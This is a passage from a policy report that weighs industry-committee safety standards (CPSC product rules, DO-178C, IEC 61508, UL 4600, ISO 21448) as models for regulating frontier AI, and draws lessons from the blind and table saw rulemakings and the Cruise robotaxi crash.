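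In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, recommended dropping the proposal, arguing that it would force manufacturers to use one company's patented technology, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. The proposal did not name a technology. CPSC had identified three systems, including the Bosch one that the International Trade Commission barred in 2017, and noted that two SawStop patents had expired. The National Consumers League's *NCL Blasts FTC for Undermining Table Saw Safety Standards* objected that the technology prevents 70 to 90 percent of injuries.

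The Commission withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, along with proposed rules on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said that it does not intend to issue final rules on these products and would need a new proposal to do so later. Peter Feldman, the acting chairman, said in a CPSC statement that the agency would not spend limited resources on rules that "diminish consumer choice". Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”* describes the withdrawals as part of a period of upheaval, in which a court had reinstated several commissioners and the Supreme Court had then suspended the order. The United States still had no voluntary or mandatory requirement for blade-stopping saws more than 22 years after the inventors' petition.

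### Committee choices and legal constraints

Both committees adopted weaker requirements than the Commission's staff had asked for, and in both cases companies already sold a safer design. This supports the sceptics' claim that a committee may know a better practice and still choose a weaker one. But the duty to defer was not the direct reason either federal rule failed. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the blind standard was inadequate, and the Commission had preliminarily found the saw standard inadequate too. The court struck down the blind rule because of how the Commission handled evidence, costs and timing, and the Commission abandoned the saw rule under new leadership.

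The duty may have had more influence earlier. While an industry standard was improving, the Commission had a reason to keep writing letters instead of starting a rulemaking it might have to stop. It took no formal step towards a rule on custom blinds until January 2015, nearly twenty years after the first industry standard for blinds.

The threat of a rule seems to have influenced the blind makers. In 2016, the year after that first step, they promised to remove most cords, and in 2022 they revised the custom requirements while the Commission was finishing its rule. The timing does not prove that the threat caused these changes, since the staff had also been pressing the makers for years. The saw votes are evidence against such influence, because both proposals failed even though the Commission had opened a rulemaking in 2011. That rulemaking never produced a federal rule, as members who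 doubted it would had expected.

### Laws with a stronger fallback

For some products, Congress has reduced the committee's incentive to stall. A 1990 law on garage-door openers, which can trap children under a closing door, made UL's existing safety requirements mandatory and gave UL until 1 June 1992 to add a second safeguard. If UL did not, the Commission had to begin its own rulemaking and finish by 31 October. The committee could still choose the details but could no longer prevent a second safeguard by failing to agree.

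A 2008 law went further for cribs, high chairs and other durable products for infants and toddlers. It requires the Commission to assess the voluntary standards and then issue mandatory ones that are substantially the same, or stricter if that would further reduce the risk of injury. The Commission does not have to show that the industry standard is inadequate, and it can use the ordinary federal rulemaking procedure without the extra findings on costs and burdens. An industry committee still has considerable influence because it writes the starting text, but the Commission can strengthen that text if it is weak.

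Congress also required the Commission to begin within a year and then issue standards for at least two product categories every six months until it had covered them all. In December 2010 the Commission approved crib standards that ended the sale of traditional drop-side cribs from June 2011, less than three years after the law passed. After issuing standards, it must keep reviewing them so that they provide the highest feasible level of safety, a more demanding test than "adequately reduce".

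The STURDY Act of December 2022 applied a similar idea to dressers and other clothing storage furniture, which can tip over onto children. Congress required a mandatory stability standard with tests covering conditions that included open and loaded drawers, carpeted floors and the weight of children up to 60 pounds. The Commission could adopt a voluntary standard that met these requirements. The standards body ASTM International published a revised standard in early 2023, the Commission adopted it in April, and it took effect that September. The Commission had also published its own rule in November 2022, so the alternative to the ASTM committee's draft was that rule rather than no rule.

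In May 2022, Congress bypassed standards and banned infant inclined sleepers. The ban covers products that hold a sleeping baby at an angle of more than ten degrees, regardless of when they were made.

These laws produced binding requirements much faster than the general procedure did for blinds or saws. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Congress chose products it was already willing to regulate, and few people publicly oppose making cribs safer. Speed also does not show how many injuries the new requirements prevented.

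### Hazards without an injury record

The Commission could argue that modular guards had not solved the problem with table saws because injury figures had stayed flat for twelve years. A regulator of frontier AI might have no such figures for biological attacks or loss of control. If nobody had died before or after a standard was introduced, the regulator could not use the death count to judge whether the standard worked. This would favour the committee if the regulator, like the Commission, had to show that the committee's standard was inadequate before replacing it.

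Comparing costs and benefits would be harder still. For blinds, the Commission estimated how many deaths and injuries its rule would prevent and put a monetary value on them. For an unprecedented catastrophe, that estimate would depend almost entirely on a disputed probability. If an accident would kill a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year at an annual probability of one in a thousand, but only 10 at one in 100,000. The court that rejected the blind rule did so partly because the Commission had used the wrong prices, and it might not accept either figure.

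Even after the blind case, a regulator can sometimes act without injury statistics. Judge Pan accepted the Commission's argument that a long enough cord could strangle a child, and cited an earlier ruling that an agency needs no experiment to predict that an unsupported stone will fall. A regulator could argue similarly about an AI model if tests showed directly that it gave an amateur working instructions for a weapon. Loss of control would be harder to argue, because experts disagree about how the harm would occur. A law modeled on the 2008 one would remove part of this burden, because the regulator could make the industry's standard binding without first proving that the standard had failed.

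## Demanding software standards in aviation and industrial control

The software standards that defenders cite require far more of developers than the standards for blinds and table saws required of manufacturers. DO-178C covers aircraft software, and IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems more generally, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure in a tank rises too high. Committees wrote both standards, which for software mainly govern the development process.

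### How committees wrote DO-178

RTCA, a non-profit organisation that advises the US government on aviation electronics, publishes the DO-178 series. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes the same text under another number. Manufacturers and aviation authorities took part in developing the standards. *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (Elliott, 2011) gives an insider's account of the committees, whose volunteer members worked by consensus.

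| Version | Committee's work | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178 | 1980–1982 | Best practices in three tiers, with no specific objectives |
| DO-178A | 1983–1985 | Strict requirements for the development process and its records |
| DO-178B | 1989–1992 | A complete rewrite, with five levels and a list of objectives for each |
| DO-178C | 2005–2011 | Corrections and clarifications, with supplements for newer methods |

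The 1982 document instructed companies to meet its intent but didn't explain how, and people soon agreed that it needed revising. DO-178A was stricter, but many companies were new to aircraft software and didn't know how to satisfy it. According to Elliott, whole projects failed because companies and certification authorities understood the requirements differently. The detailed objectives the series is known for first appeared in DO-178B, ten years after the original. The early text was as vague as sceptics would expect, but later committees still replaced it with a much stricter one.

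DO-178C took nearly seven years to develop, about twice as long as DO-178B. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) reports that the aim was to improve the standard "without raising the bar", because DO-178B already struck a good balance between effort and confidence. The committee's first instructions were to keep changes to a minimum. After many procedural discussions, it received new instructions to make whatever changes current practice required while staying compatible with DO-178B.

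Newer programming methods caused some of the longest disputes. One subgroup dealt with object-oriented programming, in which engineers build software from reusable components. It started from an existing handbook, made little progress for two years, and then abandoned the handbook after a change of people and direction. At the November 2010 meeting that was supposed to finish the whole project, some members were still criticizing this subgroup's text. Elliott remarked that the meaning of "consensus" changes as a project goes on.

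The committee eventually put the newer methods into separate supplements, which add to or change the objectives when a developer uses a particular method. This kept the main text independent of any technology, and later committees can write more supplements without revising it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, recognise DO-178C as an acceptable way to get software approved. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* sets this out for Europe. A company may propose another method, but it must persuade the authority that the method is good enough, and it cannot sell an airliner without approval.

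This changes the bargaining on the committee, because if members can't agree on how to treat a new method, a regulator judges each product individually, and companies can't predict the outcome. That had already happened with model-based design, in which engineers develop software from a formal model of its behaviour. DO-178B gave little guidance on this method, so the FAA had to assess each system separately, according to Aviation Today (2005). A manufacturer that has seen projects fail for lack of a shared understanding may well prefer a strict standard to an unclear one.

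### Levels, objectives and independent checking

DO-178C sorts software into levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. A separate safety assessment decides the level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet. The counts below come from Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a paper from NASA's project to work out the reasoning behind the standard.

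| Level | Worst effect of a malfunction | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to some people on board | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, but without deaths | 63 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | Every high-level requirement |
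| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Most objectives concern how each stage of development relates to the one before it. The developer derives software requirements from the requirements for the whole system, breaks them down into more detailed ones, and then writes code. At each step, someone must check that the new document or code complies with the previous document and that every item traces back to a requirement. Level D has far fewer objectives because the developer can skip the checks on the detailed requirements and the code.

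Levels A and B also require independence for the most important checks, meaning that the person who wrote an item cannot verify it. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), which reconstructs the standard's logic, lists the objectives that need independent checking at level B. They include the accuracy of algorithms, the compliance of code with its detailed requirements, and the coverage of tests. Level A extends independent checking to more items and adds only two objectives, one of which is among the most expensive in the standard.

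### Testing every condition

That objective is called modified condition/decision coverage. In a simplified example, an aircraft allows reverse thrust, which slows it after landing, if its left wheels (A) or its right wheels (B) are bearing weight and the pilot has pulled a lever (C). The software has to work out "(A or B) and C". Three conditions, each true or false, have eight possible combinations, as NASA notes in its software engineering handbook.

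Two tests are enough to satisfy the weaker measures of coverage. Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage* tests the same expression once with all three conditions true and once with all three false, so each condition and the result take both values. But the program would pass both tests even if a programmer had written "(A and B) and C" by mistake.

Level A requires tests which show that each condition can change the result by itself. Four are enough here:

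| Test | Left wheels (A) | Right wheels (B) | Lever (C) | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True | Allowed |
| 2 | False | False | True | Refused |
| 3 | False | True | True | Allowed |
| 4 | True | False | False | Refused |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 2 and 3 only in B, and tests 1 and 4 only in C. In each pair, the result changes. The faulty program would refuse reverse thrust in test 1, so the developer would find the mistake. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough.

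These four tests would still miss some errors. If the programmer had written "A or B, but not both", the program would pass all four and then block reverse thrust in an ordinary landing, with both sets of wheels on the ground. A test of an ordinary landing would have caught this error. For this reason, developers have to derive their tests from the requirements and use coverage to check how thorough those tests were.

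Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes an industry survey in which many developers called this rule difficult and its cost exorbitant, although part of the difficulty came from a lack of information about it. This is good evidence that the committee went beyond what its industry found comfortable. But some participants may have had commercial reasons to support strict testing. LDRA, which sells testing tools, says on its *DO-178C* page that its chief executive was instrumental in getting several test-measurement objectives into the standard, including those on code coverage.

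### IEC 61508 and its integrity levels

IEC published the first parts of IEC 61508 in 1998 and a second edition in 2010. A subcommittee on industrial measurement and control prepared it (IEC, 2010). The functional safety company exida traces much of the content to a US industry committee and an earlier German standard, and says that research by Britain's Health and Safety Executive on the causes of accidents had some influence. IEC classes the document as a basic safety publication. Other committees can build on it for their own industries, and engineers can use it directly where no standard exists for their product.

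A user of the standard first works out how much risk a safety function has to remove, then assigns the function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only in an emergency, such as closing a shutdown valve, the level limits the probability that the function fails when needed. For a function that works continuously, the level limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

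| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free testing needed on 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 4 months |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 34 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 342 years |

The last column is a calculation, not part of the standard. It shows how long 100 copies of a continuously working function would have to run without a dangerous failure to give 95 percent confidence that the function meets the upper limit of its hourly band. If a function fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of running for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5 percent when *T* is about 3/λ. For SIL 1, that means 300,000 hours in total, or 3,000 hours for each copy.

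Engineers can often calculate the failure rate of hardware from data on its parts, but they can't do this for software, which doesn't wear out and has its faults from the beginning. IEC 61508 therefore specifies methods for developing software and requires more effort at higher integrity levels, as the software company Spyrosoft explains. The numerical target still applies to the safety function as a whole, but nobody measures whether the software meets its share.

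No single authority approves industrial controls the way the FAA and EASA approve aircraft, but exida reports that suppliers were getting equipment certified to IEC 61508 by the 2000s. This suggests that a demanding consensus standard can spread without a licensing authority, at least where plant operators bear much of the damage from an explosion and have good reason to ask for certificates.

IEC 61508 changes slowly. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of a third edition, about 17 years after the second.

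### Why testing cannot show that software is safe enough

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, makes the best-known argument against relying on tests. It considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the expected wait for a first failure to 114 years, but companies can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of an expensive system. Even then, a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

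Testing can still take impractically long when developers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six experimental programs. For one of them, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. The last fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across all six, the estimates for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

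They also considered running several versions of a program, written by different teams, so that the others could outvote a faulty result from any one version. This helps greatly if the versions fail independently. But they found the arguments for assuming independence too weak, and experiments can't establish it for failures this rare.

The argument does not hold for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time is only about 16 months. This does not help with flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and that measuring it helps to show when a company has reduced a risk as far as is reasonably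 practicable. But because measurement isn't practical for all software, he thinks that standards are unlikely to require it, and that a company which merely follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. A committee that writes one standard for a whole industry can therefore end up requiring only the methods that everyone can use, even if none of its members is trying to save money.

Other specialists agree that measurement has limits. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood finds that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ladkin (2005) recommends that engineers stop claiming ultra-low failure rates, since they can't demonstrate them.

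Committees therefore turned to the development process as a substitute. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that one reason for relying on code coverage is that statistical quality control works for physical devices but not for software. But a regulator who confirms that a developer met all 71 objectives cannot work out from this how often the software will fail.

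### Whether the standards made software safer

Aviation software has an impressive safety record. Holloway, writing after about two decades of DO-178B, noted that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. Warning systems that rely heavily on software have also nearly eliminated crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground, which were once among the most common.

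It's much harder to say how much of this is due to the standard. Nearly all airliner software went through the same process, so there is no comparison group. Aircraft also have backup systems and trained pilots, and official investigators study every serious accident. Holloway himself warned that the reasons for the success are unclear, so it is hard to predict whether it will continue. In 2007 a committee of the US National Academies had already complained, in *Software for Dependable Systems*, that there was little evidence about which development methods produce dependable software. It recommended that developers make an explicit case, with evidence, that each system is dependable.

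Members of the DO-178C committee could not fully explain the standard's success. According to Holloway and Graydon, members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed little on why, and even less on why an objective applied at one software level but not another. Pothon reports that the committee had meant to write down its reasons early to help settle other arguments, but finished too late for that.

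These disagreements are evidence against the claim that committees cannot codify what experts have not settled. Members can agree to require independent checks even if one values them for catching mistakes and another for discouraging carelessness. But the DO-178C committee could rely on years of experience in which software built this way had performed well. A committee on frontier AI would have to agree on practices without such a record, and its members may disagree about whether the practices work at all.

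### Correct software with the wrong requirements

DO-178C is meant to ensure that software does what its requirements specify. Holloway and Graydon stress that this makes an aircraft safe only if the requirements are adequate, which a separate safety process is meant to ensure. If the requirements leave out a known hazard, a developer can meet every DO-178C objective and still faithfully implement a dangerous design.

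One example is the 1993 crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904 in Warsaw, which Elliott uses to illustrate a level B failure. The aircraft landed on its right wheels several seconds before its left wheels touched the runway. Its logic allowed reverse thrust only when both sides were bearing weight, so braking began late, and two people died. In the terms of the earlier example, the requirement was "A and B" when "A or B" would have slowed the aircraft sooner. Coverage tests would have confirmed that the code implemented "A and B". An investigator who counts only coding mistakes as software errors would leave this accident out, which makes the industry's record look better.

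The Boeing 737 MAX is a more serious case. Boeing added a software function, MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after faulty readings from a single sensor on each repeatedly activated MCAS. The software did what Boeing had specified, but Boeing had made fatal mistakes in letting it act repeatedly on one sensor's reading and in assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the movement.

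Boeing's safety assessment had also not rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as catastrophic. Shortly before the crashes, Holloway and Graydon had warned that the standard is unlikely to work as intended if the safety process assigns software to the wrong level. A higher level would have meant more checks on the code, but those checks alone would not have corrected the requirement.

The crashes are stronger evidence against the certification process around DO-178 than against the standard itself, and they do not show that DO-178 failed at its own task. Other committee-written guidelines cover the safety assessment of aircraft systems, and the FAA approved the aircraft after delegating much of the certification work to Boeing. The design received weak scrutiny, and a demanding software standard did not make up for it.

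Frontier AI developers would face this problem more often, because they decide for themselves what their models should and shouldn't do. Holloway and Graydon advise against adopting DO-178C alone in any field where software developers write their own requirements.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

DO-178 was strict largely because a company that rejected the standard still had to satisfy a certifying authority. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get similar approval before releasing a frontier model, so an AI committee is closer to the bargaining example with no regulator. Customers can supply some of the missing pressure, as they did with IEC 61508, but those customers were often protecting their own plants and workers.

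Aircraft manufacturers can also be hurt by each other's accidents. A crash makes passengers nervous about flying, kills identifiable people, and leads to a public investigation. The same is only partly true of AI. A disaster traced to one model would probably damage the whole industry, and developers could be among the victims if they lost control of a powerful system. But if a terrorist built a weapon using several tools, including an AI model, investigators might never establish how much the model had helped, and a careless developer could escape blame.

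Aircraft functions are much easier to specify than those of a general-purpose AI model. Butler and Finelli note that digital systems at first performed the same functions as the analogue equipment they replaced, so engineers already knew what the software had to do. A general-purpose model answers questions that its developer never anticipated, and there is no complete list of requirements to check it against. A checker also cannot trace a requirement such as "do not help to make a weapon" to particular lines of code, because the behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. A few prompts may exercise every line of the program that runs the model, so full coverage of the code would reveal almost nothing about how the model behaves.

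However, a regulator may learn more from testing an AI model than from testing a flight-control system, because developers can run many copies of the model at once and don't have to wait for a real flight. By the same calculation as for the integrity levels, about three million conversations without a dangerous answer would give 95 percent confidence that the rate of dangerous answers is below one in a million. But someone would have to judge all three million answers, and the test conversations would have to resemble real ones. Malicious users break that assumption because they search for the rare prompts that produce dangerous answers.

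Defenders could most reasonably relax the condition of long practice. The original DO-178 appeared when software in aircraft was still fairly new, and it was useful mainly as a basis for discussion between companies and authorities. The strict version came a decade later, after two attempts that had caused confusion. Frontier AI committees could begin in the same way, but they would have less time to learn from failed attempts if models become dangerous within a few years. The research institute SRI suggests a possible shortcut in its report on assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. These structured arguments can in principle adapt to new techniques faster than guidelines such as DO-178C, but they still need an assessor who can recognise a bad argument.

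All this concerns the trained model. Developers also write ordinary software around the model, for example to control who can copy it, record what it does or cut off its access to other computers. Engineers can specify these functions, trace the requirements to code and test each condition, so existing software standards could apply to them with far fewer changes.

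## Standards for self-driving vehicles written before practice had settled

Unlike the committee behind DO-178C, the people who wrote the first safety standards for self-driving vehicles had almost no record of what worked. Companies still disagreed about which sensors a car needs, how much of the driving to leave to machine learning, and how to tell when a car no longer needs a human driver. If the sceptics are right about unsettled practice, these standards should have been too vague to apply or soon become obsolete.

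Two standards that apply to self-driving vehicles were written before practice had settled. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. ISO issued it as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022.

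### How UL 4600 works

UL 4600 is a goal-based standard built around the safety case. A developer starts with a broad claim, such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe on these streets", and divides it into smaller claims until a test, an analysis or an operating record can support each one. The developer must also explain why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why these add up to the broad one. A critic can challenge any of these steps, for example by showing that the evidence is weak, or that an important claim is missing even though the others are true. The broad claim applies only to a stated use and environment, so a good case for a campus shuttle does not show that a lorry is safe on a motorway.

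Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was the lead technical contributor. "We're standardizing the safety case", he said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Most of the standard's 281 pages list things a developer might forget, from lightning hitting a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. Each clause contains a requirement followed by "prompt elements", which range from mandatory to recommended. A developer may leave out a topic that doesn't apply to its vehicle, but has to justify the omission.

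Members of the development team assess the technical substance of the safety case, and an independent assessor then audits mainly whether it is complete and traceable, according to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021). The assessor may work for the same company. The developer does not have to show the safety case to anyone outside the company and receives no certificate.

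UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims still hold once vehicles are on the road, but it sets no pass mark. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) criticises the standard for offering no benchmarks for road tests and no criteria for safety or performance. Each developer has to decide how safe is safe enough and defend that choice in its own safety case.

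### A safety case for detecting pedestrians

Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars at up to 25 miles per hour on lit city streets. At that speed a car covers 11.2 metres a second. If the software needs half a second to react and the brakes then take 6 metres per second off the speed every second, the car stops in about 16 metres. The company decides that the car must detect pedestrians at least 20 metres away. Part of its safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

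| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car detects pedestrians at 20 metres or more reliably enough to be acceptably safe |
| Argument | The car can stop in 16 metres; the tests cover the streets, light and weather it will meet; missed pedestrians are rare enough |
| Evidence | Braking tests; 2 pedestrians missed in 10,000 recorded encounters; 3 false detections per 1,000 kilometres |
| Indicator | Share of visible pedestrians whom cars in service first detect at less than 20 metres; above 2 in 10,000, the company reopens the case |

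*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the draft that went to a vote required evidence for a claim like this to include at least the rates of missed and false detections. False detections matter because a car that brakes hard for a person who isn't there may be hit from behind.

An assessor could ask whether the 10,000 encounters included wheelchair users or people carrying large boxes. If not, the argument has a gap, however good the two error rates are. The assessor could also point out that, at 2 misses in 10,000, a fleet passing a million pedestrians a day would miss 200 of them at 20 metres. The company would then have to argue something more, perhaps that its cars nearly always detect these people a moment later, or that few of them are in the car's path. But the assessor could not reject the case on the miss rate alone,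 because UL 4600 sets no limit on it.

### ISO 21448 and situations nobody has thought of

An older car standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a coding error. ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies. For example, a camera dazzled by the setting sun may fail to detect a cyclist even though nothing has broken. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developer knows about them.

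| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | Improve the design or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable | Search through tests and driving; show that what remains is rare enough |
| **Not hazardous** | Keep these scenarios safe as the design changes | No action needed until someone discovers them |

Development should shrink both groups of hazardous scenarios. Once testers discover that low sun blinds the camera, that scenario moves from unknown to known. It stops being hazardous if the company adds radar that still detects the cyclist, or if the car refuses to drive towards a low sun. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the original part of the approach is its explicit treatment of unknown hazards.

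*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that a smaller group of scenarios does not always pose a smaller risk. A thousand hazards that each occur once in a billion kilometres add up to one event per million kilometres, while a single hazard that occurs every 10,000 kilometres is a hundred times more frequent. The developer therefore has to weigh how often each known scenario occurs and how much harm it could do, and use statistical tests to argue that unknown scenarios are rare.

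Critics find the standard imprecise where precision matters most. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard offers 16 ways to evaluate the remaining risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios exist or how likely they are. (SOTIF, the standard's subject, stands for "safety of the intended functionality".) *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) adds that the standard frequently uses the term "hazardous behaviour" without defining it. Two companies could sort the same scenarios differently and both believe they had followed the standard.

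### What the committees left out

UL 4600 took less than two years. In April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, Koopman's colleague Mike Wagner gave a talk at Underwriters Laboratories. Deborah Prince, who managed the organisation's standards programme, then began discussing a new standard with him. Koopman's company drafted much of the content, and a panel of 31 experts approved it after hundreds of comments from interested parties. The panel included people from Uber, Aurora, Argo AI, Nissan, Intel and the US Department of Transportation. It also had members from an insurer, several universities and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. Underwriters Laboratories published the standard on 1 April 2020.

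The panel reached agreement without choosing sensors, a test programme or an acceptable accident rate. Koopman and Prince describe this flexibility as deliberate, because the industry had not settled on a technology. It also made agreement easier. A company that thought its rivals were using the wrong sensors could still vote for the standard, because each company could argue for its own choice. The developers on the panel gave up little by approving a voluntary standard that allowed them to appoint an employee as assessor and keep the safety case secret. They would have had more reason to object to a text requiring outside assessors and publication, though that doesn't prove any of them demanded the terms that were adopted.

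ISO worked in stages. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* observes that the 2019 specification was meant for cars supervised by a human, which left out driverless cars, the hardest case. ISO's rules let the committee issue such a specification by simple majority, without the wider ballot that nearly stopped ISO 45001. The full standard, which covers every level of automation, followed three years later. ISO publishes little about how its drafting groups settle arguments, so it is hard to tell which members wanted precise limits and which resisted them.

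Neither committee locked the industry into an early method. The UL panel had published a second edition by March 2022 and a third in March 2023, a much faster pace than IEC 61508's. The third edition added lorries. A separate panel had been writing a standard for them, but its members decided that lorries differed too little from cars to justify one, according to *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* by UL Standards & Engagement (the non-profit publisher's current name). Koopman told people who thought it was too early for a standard that UL 4600 requires no particular design and can change every year or two.

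### Who follows the standards

Nobody can count the companies that conform to UL 4600, because a company that passes its assessment need not announce it. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". Public statements are therefore better evidence of interest than of conformity. UL Standards & Engagement reports that Gatik, which operates driverless lorries, calls the standard the ideal foundation for its safety case. Uber, whose head of safety sat on the standard's panel, published its own safety-case framework in July 2019, while the standard was still a draft. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) was more reserved, calling UL 4600 a "suggested standard" and stressing that it prescribes no overall design process.

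Interest in UL 4600 has continued as the technology has changed. Prince has said that China is adopting it as a national standard and that a Japanese research institute is studying it. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (April 2026) described ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient by themselves for highly automated vehicles and recommended UL 4600 as one way to fill the gap. This is evidence against the sceptics' prediction that an early standard would soon be obsolete, but much weaker evidence about whether the vehicles became safer.

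### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the crash from two reports commissioned by Cruise, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The robotaxi began tracking the woman 38 seconds before it hit her. It lost track of her two seconds before the impact, just after the other car had struck her, and then recognised her only intermittently. She entered its lane about 0.8 seconds before the impact, and braking at that instant would have prevented the robotaxi from hitting her. Instead, the robotaxi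 hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and misclassified the collision as a side impact. It began to move again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before a remote operator could intervene.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the crash was a functional insufficiency, the kind of problem ISO 21448 addresses. For Cruise, it was apparently an unknown hazard. Its staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to keep track of someone in such circumstances, and the Quinn Emanuel report includes the phrase "insane hypothetical". Koopman replied that developers' personal judgement of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

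The detection claim in the worked example would have held up here, since the car had noticed the woman long before it needed to brake. The missing claims were about what the car should assume when a pedestrian disappears beside another vehicle, and what it must know before it moves after a collision. Koopman recommends that a car locate every nearby pedestrian, including any under the vehicle, before it moves. A company that had to justify its pull-over manoeuvre in writing might have noticed that it had no evidence the car would do this. Or it might have dismissed the scenario as too unlikely to include, as Cruise's staff did afterwards.

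The collision can't show whether UL 4600 works, because Koopman's account does not establish whether Cruise followed it. Both commissioned reports excluded safety engineering practices from their scope, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the Quinn Emanuel report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. The case does illustrate how little the public would have learned from a private assessment, since Cruise could have kept the result to itself whether or not it conformed.

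Cruise's conduct after the crash raises a separate problem. More than 100 people at the company knew about the dragging by the time it talked to regulators, yet Cruise left it out of its first two written reports to the federal regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) complained that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks later. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company cut almost a quarter of its workforce. The DMV had the power to stop a fleet or demand a video, which UL 4600 does not give an assessor.

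### From voluntary safety cases to permits

For nearly a decade, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, only encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments. Most submitted general descriptions of their products, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme that would have required members to supply an independent assessment of their safety cases, according to PolicyRisk's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*. The US Department of Transportation withdrew the proposal in 2026.

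California has gone further. Rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 require a company to submit a safety case covering at least 14 topics before it can get a permit. The DMV evaluates the substance of the case and may hire outside experts to help. It has not made UL 4600 compulsory. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, so companies must instead state which standards and methods they applied. They must also describe how their evidence supports the case, but they need not submit all of that evidence.

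Some commenters objected that the DMV was asking for more than UL 4600's definition of a safety case includes, but the DMV rejected the objection. Regulators had taken a ready-made concept from a voluntary standard, which also gave companies a reason to argue that the law should require no more than the standard did.

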